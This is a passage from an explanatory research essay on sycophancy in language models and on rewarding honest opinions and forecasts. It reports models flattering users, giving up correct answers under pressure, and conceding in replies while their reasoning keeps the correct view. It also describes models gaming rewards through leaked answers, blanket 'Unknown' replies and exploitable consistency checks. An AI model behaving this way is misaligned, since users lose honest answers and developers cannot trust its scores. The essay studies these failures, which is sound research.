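*A* is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance is over the answers the model gave before training, and it is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. In the example, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (e² − e¹) ≈ 1.12, and dividing it by *Z* ≈ 4.59 gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

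When optimisation is weak, only average scores matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few flattering answers with exceptional scores can raise agreement even if corrections score better on average.

The product, 0.4 × 0.6 in the example, is largest for a model that is evenly split and close to zero for one that nearly always gives the same answer. If the model had started out endorsing the belief only 1% of the time, the same scores and the same β would have raised that to just 2.7%. Knowing the answer therefore partly protects a model from the judges' bias. Many models presumably start out less firm on contested opinions, so the bias could move them more.

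### What reward models actually prefer

The formula doesn't show how often real reward models favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues measured it. They took factual quiz questions and added a user's mistaken view, either as a tentative suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

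The reward model scored agreeing answers higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. This happened slightly more often with the challenge than with the suggestion. To test whether these scores predicted behaviour, the team sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

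The formula allows that last result even though the reward models preferred the correction on most questions. The model's behavior changes most on questions where it is undecided, so a minority of such questions can dominate the total. A few very high scores can also dominate it. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened.

All of these questions had right answers, so judges could favour a response for accurately correcting a mistake. Opinions can't be checked for accuracy, so judges lack that reason to favour disagreement, although a well-argued dissent may still impress them. The 30 to 40% figure therefore doesn't apply to opinions, where the share could well be higher.

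Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop the amplification, a penalty subtracted from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the lead of those answers and leaves endorsement at 40%. They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. To use the method, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement and must also know that the user is wrong. On matters of opinion, a developer could still use a penalty to hold agreement at the starting model's rate, but there is no particular reason to think that rate is the honest one.

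### Evidence from judges and users

Researchers had seen signs of the bias well before this theory. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in human preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, when truthfulness and other qualities were held constant. Wen and colleagues (2024) showed a related weakness of approval rewards. After RLHF, their models became better at persuading time-limited human judges that answers were correct, but no better at the tasks.

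In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. Users had complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even plainly harmful ones. According to Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on momentary like-or-dislike ratings. People who give such ratings are judging answers to their own questions, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. This incident can't confirm their conjecture, because the update was not compared with an identical one trained on independent ratings.

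Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing in *Science*, studied sycophancy in personal advice, where a right answer rarely exists. AI models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. Participants then discussed real conflicts from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those given sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and more eager to use the model again. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 75% of participants in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. The sycophantic answers barely mentioned the other person's point of view.

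The wish to use the model again is the more relevant result here, because it suggests that ordinary users would reward agreement if their ratings became the training score. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that this preference for agreement has limits. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision. One version of the chatbot had an ordinary prompt, and another had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again.

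The two results are compatible if people like some validation but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already favored the participant's side: 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic version. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have liked a neutral chatbot even more than the ordinary one.

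Conlon and Schwardmann also found that one-sided advice need not harden opinions. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. This is probably because even a biased list of considerations includes some that the person had missed. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the choices would be further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, so their result doesn't contradict this finding, which compares AI with no AI.

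### Is sycophancy growing?

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested 50 widely cited claims about language models by rerunning the experiments behind them on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It classed a claim as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of that period. In 2023, for example, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, while recent models rarely invent any.

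Of the 50 claims Queen and Zou tested, eleven were about sycophancy and deception, and six of those no longer held. One effect that faded was models' habit of abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. Only three of the 50 claims had strengthened. One of them was about praise, which follows the user's stated preference more closely in newer models than in the original study. Gubailovsky's headline on the study, that models flatter more and more, is broader than this result.

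The effect that faded concerns answers a developer can check, while the one that grew concerns judgements of quality that nobody can look up. We would expect this pattern if training with outcome-checked rewards fixed the first effect and approval rewards kept encouraging the second. The evidence is only suggestive, because there is just one claim of each kind and Queen and Zou did not study how the models were trained.

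Other evidence makes it doubtful that models have stopped caving on facts. Illingworth (2026) reports in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The published report names only two of the models, so it is hard to tell how far the result applies to the newest ones. Short tests may also miss failures that take time to appear. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) used an AI to play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and every model tested gave way more often as the conversation went on.

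Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a trend over time on questions that mostly have no single right answer. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the considerations on each side. The share of considerations supporting the user didn't clearly rise. This is consistent with Queen and Zou's result on praise, because a model can become more complimentary about a user's work without giving more one-sided advice. The trend depends on which behaviour one measures, so the studies don't support a general statement that models are becoming more or less sycophantic.

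### What would make an opinion honest?

People can honestly answer whether a city should end its rent cap even if the question has no true answer. Honesty only requires them to state their view, or to say that they don't have a settled one.

Researchers can't observe a model's view directly, so they look for signs that its answer depends on the audience. A reasonable working standard is that a model should give the same verdict to everyone who supplies the same relevant information. The wording can vary, so a model can use different words to tell a nervous beginner and a professional editor that a story needs work. The verdict can also vary with relevant circumstances, since advice to take a risky job may be good for someone with savings and bad for someone with none. A model breaks the standard if it changes its verdict because someone hopes to hear "yes".

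It is a standard for behaviour, and four kinds of test check parts of it.

#### Swapping the user's view

The most direct test is to ask the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and compare the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the thirty decisions. In its first reply, the ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration supported the leaning in the message.

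A researcher can also keep the opinion the same and change who holds it. Rajtmajer (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, had seven models judge posts from two Reddit forums, one where people ask whether they behaved badly and one for unpopular opinions. The models judged each post both as a story about someone else and as the user's own. They consistently softened or withheld criticism when the post was presented as the user's own, and the effect was largest when the user seemed lonely or distressed. The models often gave a non-committal answer instead of agreeing outright, which a test that counts only agreement would miss.

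Both versions of the test assume that the researcher controls what the model knows about the user. In real use, a model may infer a view the user never stated. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that models reflected a person's viewpoint more closely only when they could infer it accurately. User profiles stored in memory increased plain agreement the most, by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could therefore pass a swap test in a fresh conversation but fail it with the same user a month later.

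#### Applying pressure

In a pressure test, a model gives an answer, the user objects, and the model is asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran this test on eleven leading models with 240 short moral stories, each ending in a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable". A model may change its answer just because it is asked again, so they also replayed every conversation without the user's objection. The effect of an objection is the difference between how often models changed their answers with it and without it.

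They compared users who asserted the opposite verdict with users who disputed the answer without offering one. The models that gave way to the former were mostly not the ones that gave way to the latter:

| Model | Extra changes when the user asserts the opposite verdict | Extra changes when the user only expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 points | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 points | 4 points |
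| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points | 15 points |

Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of pressure was −0.01, so a single sycophancy score would rank models differently depending on how the objection was worded.

Huang and Zhang had sampled each model's verdict on each story 21 times in advance. The effects were almost 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts were divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. This resembles the product in Shapira and colleagues' formula, where an undecided model also moves most, although here the model moves within a conversation rather than through training.

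It is also harder to tell whether a model is being dishonest when it changes its mind about a moral question. On factual questions, researchers can distinguish a model that knows the answer and drops it from one that never knew. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that a GPT model abandoned an answer it knew in 17 to 19% of trials, which looks like dishonesty, and deferred without knowing the answer in 14 to 15%, which looks like ignorance. A moral story has no answer key, so the nearest substitute is the model's own consistency. If a model calls an action wrong in 11 of 21 samples and "acceptable" after an objection, it may never have had a settled belief.

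#### Comparing the shift with a Bayesian's

Neither test allows for the possibility that the user's opinion is evidence. If an experienced editor thinks a story is worth publishing, a reader should take that into account. When the model can assign a probability to a claim, Bayes' rule determines how much the user's opinion should change that probability.

Suppose a model gives a story a 30% chance of being worth publishing, and the author says it is. The model thinks authors say this of 80% of publishable stories and 60% of unpublishable ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, which raises the probability to about 36%. If the speaker were an independent editor who praises 80% of publishable stories and only 20% of the rest, the probability would rise to about 63%. By its own assumptions, a model that reaches 63% on the author's word alone is about 27 points too high. Huang and Zhang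 cite Atwell and colleagues (2025) for a test that scores a model's changes of answer by comparing them with this kind of consistent updating.

A researcher can run this test without knowing whether the story is good. The researcher asks the model for its starting probability and its estimate of how reliable such speakers are, then checks whether its final probability follows from them. The test also catches a model that ignores the editor, because its probability will have moved too little.

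Research on factual questions gives some reason to expect models to weigh users' opinions poorly. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 openly available models questions along with a user's wrong answer, worded in 21 ways. A user's claim to be an expert changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. Someone weighing testimony should give far more weight to expertise than to the pronoun. But part of the drop may come from the question itself, since a model could read "what do we think" as a request to repeat the group's opinion.

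The calculation is harder to justify for pure value judgements. To treat a stranger's view on elephants in zoos as evidence, the model has to estimate how often strangers are right about ethics, and there is no record to check that estimate against. The test can then show only that the model's numbers are consistent with one another.

#### Looking for predictable updates

A further test uses the *martingale property*, which holds that a rational person can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Anyone who could foresee that tomorrow's evidence would raise their confidence should raise it today. In symbols,

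expected later probability = current probability

Suppose a model is 70% confident in a claim and is about to consult some evidence. It assigns an 80% chance that the evidence will be favourable if the claim is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. Its confidence then has a 68% chance of rising to about 82% and a 32% chance of falling to about 44%. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 70%.

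*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes a measure of confirmation bias developed by He and colleagues (2025). They recorded the probabilities a model gave for many claims before and after reasoning, then tested whether the starting value predicted the change. If claims that start at 70% end at 76% on average, while claims that start at 30% end at 24%, reasoning is making the model more confident in its initial judgement. The measure doesn't require known correct answers, so it can be applied to contested questions. Models with more of this bias also did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers, which suggests that the measure detects a real fault in reasoning.

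A sycophantic model can still pass. Suppose a model starts at 50% and moves 20 points towards whatever the user believes. If users are evenly divided, it ends at 70% half the time and 30% the other half. The average is still 50%, so the starting value doesn't predict which way the model will move. Finding this fault requires comparing the size of each shift with the strength of the user's testimony as evidence, as the Bayesian test does.

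### Can training improve opinions generally?

If these tests all measured a single trait, a developer could train a model to pass one of them and expect it to improve on the rest. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* looked for such a trait. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning, which differs from honesty. It gives the example of an imaginary chatbot in 1543 that has learned from church texts. The chatbot would be dishonest if it believed Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun but denied it to please a clergyman. It could also sincerely deny the claim because the Pope does, which would be honest even though it had not examined the evidence.

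The study names seven ways to fall short of truth-seeking and tried to measure each:

| Failure | How the study measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding confusion behind technical detail, bending answers to avoid offence, or repeating common wisdom | An AI judge built around a debate | Correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the starting belief predicts the change | More bias went with worse forecasts and reviews |
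| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether a user's unexplained support for a false answer changes the considerations the model writes down | Fewer opposing considerations and worse answers |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the answers to other questions | Strong correlation with the models' ratings on LMArena |
| Claims too vague to be wrong | Whether the answer helps another model predict related facts | No correlation with those ratings |

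LMArena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It is an awkward standard here because the votes are themselves approval judgements and could favour agreeable answers. A consistency measure that tracks the votes may partly reflect what voters like.

Transfer between the measures was weak. Training a model on one measure failed to improve its results on another, or made them worse, about half the time. Only two combinations transferred significantly, each within a single subject: training for consistency reduced confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy improved consistency on forecasts. Across different prompts, accuracy at forecasting was uncorrelated with accuracy at academic review. The researchers call the study preliminary, and some comparisons used models from before mid-2024. Still, the results give little support to the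 idea that rewarding one measurable virtue will improve a model's opinions overall.

One of its training methods is particularly relevant to opinions. The researchers took human answers to open questions, some from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and listed the considerations in each. They rewarded the model for the share of those considerations it mentioned and did not penalize it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. After this training, the model did much better on other measures in other subjects, mainly because it learned to use much longer reasoning.

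This avoids some of the judges' bias because the score depends on which arguments the model considered, not on whether anyone liked its verdict. A model could still learn to list objections and then side with the user. The researchers had the impression that the training improved brainstorming but did not obviously improve judgement. They followed it with a reward for accurate forecasts, hoping to add judgement, but the combination worked poorly.

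### Why a stable opinion may still be wrong or insincere

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer everyone that keeping elephants in zoos is acceptable if the enclosure is large enough. It gives this answer to both zookeepers and animal-rights campaigners, and does not change it under pressure. Its stated confidence is always 80%, so it never moves in a predictable direction. The model would pass the swap test, the pressure test and the martingale test. It could also pass the Bayesian test if it answered that strangers' views on the subject carry no information.

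None of this would show that the opinion is good, since the chatbot of 1543 could have given every visitor the same answer about the Sun. Stability is also weak evidence of how the model arrived at its view. Huang and Zhang inserted ready-made answers into a conversation as though the model had already given them. Some models were less likely to give way when the answer came with a supporting argument, but filler of the same length that claimed careful deliberation and offered no argument had much of the same effect. In their arithmetic tests, a worked solution could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one.

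The opinion could also be insincere. Rewarding stability teaches a model to repeat a verdict, whether the developer chose it or the model would have reached it by itself. A model trained to oppose a ban on elephants in zoos would be lying consistently if its own reasoning favoured a ban, and repeating a slogan if it had no view. Neutrality can also be insincere, when a model that has reached a conclusion tells every user that there are good points on both sides.

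A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it has changed its mind or is lying. In Huang's 25-turn conversations, the correct position often remained in the reasoning while the model conceded the point in its reply, which looks more like lying. But the truth-seeking study found that a user's opinion could also change which considerations appeared in the reasoning, and then the reasoning and the reply would match. Models may also think of objections that they don't write down.

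Probes of a model's internal activity are hard to use on matters of opinion. Ying and colleagues' probes needed labelled examples of sycophantic lies, and a researcher can't label a stated opinion as a lie without already knowing the model's actual opinion.

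## How can a forecast be rewarded before its outcome is known?

Most forecasts can be checked by waiting, unlike the claim that it is wrong to keep elephants in zoos. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June, its developer will know by July whether the bill passed. Until then, the forecast is as hard to check as an opinion, so a developer who wants to score it immediately has to rely on a judge.

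The outcome is also only weak evidence of whether the forecast was right. If the bill fails, 70% could still have been right, because bills with a 70% chance fail three times in ten. A score for probabilities therefore has to work on average, over many forecasts.

### The Brier score

A *proper scoring rule* is a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when forecasters report their real probability. Most of the research on training forecasters uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

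Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better, so training uses the negative of this number as the reward. A model that believes the bill has a 70% chance can expect these losses:

| Reported probability | Loss if the bill passes | Loss if it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In general, if the model's real probability is *q*, then

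expected loss = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the loss from uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the loss from misreporting, which is zero only when *p* = *q*.

The first term also gives a forecaster a reason to learn more, which a reward for *calibration* alone would not. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen 70% of the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives a 10% chance to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful, and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

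A right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage honest confidence. A model that is 70% sure and has to answer yes or no scores best by always answering yes. According to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), rewarding correctness favours concentrating on the most likely answer, while a proper score favours preserving the whole distribution. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on questions with free-form answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Rewarding accuracy alone left the model badly overconfident. But a Brier-style reward alone led it to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Under the paper's version of the score, a guess with a 5% chance of being right gains only 0.0025 on average over no guess. Adding a separate point for a correct answer cut the "Unknown" answers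 to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honest confidence still scores best.

A judge's preferences are different because they depend on the stated number. Suppose a founder asks whether her company will survive five years, and the model believes the chance, *q*, is 30%. The judge likes encouraging answers, so the reward for reporting a chance *p* is the negative Brier score plus a bonus of *c* × *p*. The report with the highest expected reward is *q* + *c*/2, so a bonus with *c* = 0.4 moves it from 30% to 50%. If the judge scores the answer before any outcome exists, only the bonus remains and the best report is 100%. A judge who prefers confidence to good news would push the forecast to whichever extreme is nearer.

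*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of an AI judge. The judge evaluates the same information that the forecaster saw, so it can pass on its own biases. Looking up what happened afterwards adds new information.

The proof that honesty scores best applies to a forecaster that chooses its report based on its own beliefs. Training changes a model's reports according to the reward they receive, whatever the model believes. If a model believes an event is 70% likely but such events happen only half the time, the reward pushes its stated number towards 50%. Its belief may move too, or it may learn to state a number it doesn't believe, and the score is the same in both cases.

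### Training on events that have already happened

Developers can avoid the wait by asking the model about events that happened after its training data ends. The developers already know the outcomes, but the model still has to forecast them.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability and received the negative Brier score as its reward. It saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes. A larger run added 100,000 automatically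 generated questions.

On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best trained model had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Polymarket's prices were still clearly better, with a Brier score of 0.151.

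In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used a different proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions with outcomes days to several weeks away. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

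Both studies gave the model its evidence, whereas *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models search the web and asked them about events that had not yet happened. Each evening the system chose 500 questions that were due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F. It saved each model's searches, reasoning and forecast, looked up the outcomes the following evening, and only then computed the rewards and updated the model. Over eight days of training, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved in three small models. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones.

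In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) again used settled Polymarket questions, but let the model search for information. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 questions, each with a cutoff 7 to 90 days before the outcome, and hid the market price from it. Calibration error on 265 test questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%, partly because submitting no forecast earned a lower reward than answering 50%.

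In the paper's headline result, the trained model beat every leading model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Afifi and colleagues had chosen to keep questions on which the crowd was undecided, and without the price none of these models gained much from the evidence. With the price visible, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the crowd's 0.189, mostly by moving towards the crowd's forecast. The improvement in calibration, which appeared in every version of the experiment, is therefore better evidence for the training.

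### How training can spoil a proper score

Turtel and colleagues (2025) found that standard GRPO pushed forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Without safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one answer the model wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", a certainty that its reasoning doesn't support.

They blame the step in which GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Take an event that happens 90% of the time, and a group with two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The advantage of the 100% forecast is:

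| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, and training moves the model away from false certainty. The division makes the loss and the gains the same size, so the frequent gains outweigh the rare loss. The quantity that updates the model is then no longer proper, even though the Brier score is. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges, though some answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that extreme forecasts can also appear after too many passes over the same questions, and suggests stopping training early.

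Leaked outcomes are harder to remove. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks in the material a model reads from leaks in what it learned during its original training. The choice of question can also leak the outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone scoring the question in 2025 must already know the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar way. Search engines also leak outcomes. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute because the ranking reflected later interest.

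If the answer leaks into the material a model sees, the model can earn rewards by finding clues, and it learns to do that instead of weighing evidence. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, over 40% of those that passed the first checks still contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. To prevent leaks, Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, filtered pages by date and had another AI model inspect each result. FutureWorld avoids the problem by asking questions before anyone knows the answer, although its models can still look up betting odds and copy them.

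Even an unambiguous outcome gives little evidence about whether the reasoning behind a forecast was sound. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 open Polymarket questions and checked the errors in them by hand. Attempts with flawed reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts with sound reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce every word that led to a rewarded forecast, so rewarding a lucky forecast also reinforces the bad reasoning behind it.

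Luck should average out over enough independent questions, but many questions depend on the same event. The winner of the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to a large share of questions about American politics in 2025, so a model that assumed the right winner would have been rewarded on all of them. It could learn to explain what happened instead of giving weight to several possible outcomes.

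*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) gives slight evidence that training on outcomes can improve the form of a model's reasoning more than its substance. After training, a measure of how often the model used an explicit forecasting method rose from 0.25 to 0.96, while a measure of how well it linked evidence to the outcome rose only from 0.67 to 0.70.

The remaining fault comes from leaving out questions that haven't resolved. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2036?", and 30 of the events will happen by then. By 2026, ten have happened, so those questions have resolved as "yes". None can have resolved as "no", because there are ten years left. A forecast of 100% scores best on the resolved questions, although the right average across all 100 is 30%. Even a proper score rewards the wrong number when the sample is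 biased in this way. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this in their 2025 test set by keeping only questions originally due to close by the time they built it.

Models get most of their practice on events that resolve quickly and clearly, a bias that is hard to avoid. Han and colleagues found no retrievable answer for 35.65% of questions at the scheduled time and discarded them, including some that would have resolved later. *Future-as-Label* also dropped events that its AI resolver couldn't settle with high confidence. Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, and questions generated from news favour events that happened over those that didn't and so went unreported.

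### Rewarding the reasoning before the outcome

Chai and colleagues tried to reward forecasts without waiting for outcomes or using past ones. Their model works in stages, and at the end of each it writes down its current probability, its evidence and what to look up next, then discards the raw search results. An AI judge without access to the outcome scores each stage on the searches, the treatment of sources, the inference, the basis for the probability and the accuracy of the notes. The reward is the average of these scores, or −1 if the model makes up a fact or commits another serious violation.

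A 35-billion-parameter model first learned to work in stages by imitating examples. Training on the judge's scores then improved its Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, where the market scored 0.134. All 26 Polymarket forecasts that the model made with more than 90% confidence were correct.

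So an approval reward can improve forecasts when the judge answers narrow questions. But when the same base model worked without stages and received one score for the whole attempt, one of the two training algorithms made its Polymarket forecasts worse, lowering accuracy from 70% to 65%. The main comparisons also don't include an otherwise identical model trained on outcomes, so they don't show whether approval or outcome rewards work better.

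For short-range questions, a developer can check the judge by waiting to see whether the reasoning it scored highly led to better forecasts. The developer would not have this check for a judge of forecasts for 2045.

### Questions that resolve in years or never

Some questions may never have an outcome. For example, if a city keeps its rent cap through 2030, no later observation can show whether a forecast was good for the question "If the city ends its rent cap by 2030, will construction double by 2035?"

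Without an outcome, and short of scoring a model against other respondents, a developer can still test whether its forecasts fit together. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

- the city ends the cap: 50%
- construction doubles, if the city ends the cap: 60%
- both happen: 40%

The last number should be 50% × 60% = 30%. Someone who could bet with the model at its own probabilities would exploit the mistake with three bets on contracts that pay 100 cents. The table gives the bettor's gain or loss in cents:

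| Bet | Cap ends, construction doubles | Cap ends, construction doesn't double | Cap stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "both happen" for 40 | −60 | +40 | +40 |
| Buy "construction doubles" for 60, with a refund if the cap stays | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Sell 0.6 of a contract on "the cap stays" for 30 | +30 | +30 | −30 |
| **Total** | **+10** | **+10** | **+10** |

The bettor makes 10 cents whatever happens, and can work this out today.

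Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure. They wrote ten kinds of check, including the conditional one above, and scored each set of forecasts by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from it. A set failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. They built checks on an event and its opposite from questions on forecasting sites, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of them.

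They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had resolved. The correlation between a model's violations of the conditional check and its Brier score was 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news. The check on opposites was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. They tested only a small number of models, and part of the link exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

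For long-range forecasts, they published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. A developer can already rank models by consistency on these questions, and in 2028 can check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

#### Repairing the inconsistencies

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be worse, making them consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their program asked the model several related questions, found the consistent set of probabilities that a bettor would use against its answers, and replaced the original forecast with the one from that set. Repeating this made the model more consistent on the checks the program used to correct its forecasts, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks.

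Making forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 70%. Adjusting these to add up to 100% changes them to about 40% and 60%. If the evidence supports 80% for the event, the adjustment has moved its forecast further from the truth. We know the original pair contains an error because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but we can't tell from this which number to trust.

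This experiment changed answers after the model had given them, so it doesn't show what training on consistency would do. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model could game such a reward. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass the checks on opposites and rewordings, but it would fail the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%. They therefore suggest using many kinds of check, or having an adversary look for the ones a model is likely to fail.

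Consistency is also an incomplete test of honesty. If a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 120%, they can't express a coherent belief. But a model could inflate a whole set of related forecasts to please an optimistic investor without breaking any rule of probability.

#### Learning from later forecasts

When a question stays open for years, a developer can also see how the forecast changes. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes a system called Milkyway that returns to the same open question several times. It compares its notes from different dates to identify what it should have tracked earlier, then uses those lessons in its next attempt. The system's notes change, but the underlying model stays the same.

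A developer could score a forecast against next year's forecast instead of the outcome. In principle this still rewards honesty, because a rational forecaster's current probability is also its best prediction of its later one (the martingale property). But a model that forecasts 10% every year, regardless of the news, would get a perfect score. The later forecast is useful only if it responds to new evidence, and a model that makes both forecasts can repeat the same mistake in both.

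### Does short-range skill carry over?

The case for training on questions that resolve soon depends largely on whether the skill carries over to long-range forecasts. A model that learns to weigh evidence and express uncertainty about next week might do the same for 2045. But it might also learn habits that work only over short periods, such as assuming that little will change.

Paleka and colleagues warned in *Pitfalls* that training on questions in date order teaches only short-range prediction, because the model has always just learned about the events preceding each question. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, but their test questions resolved from May to August 2025, within a few months of the end of the training period. Accuracy gradually fell even over those months.

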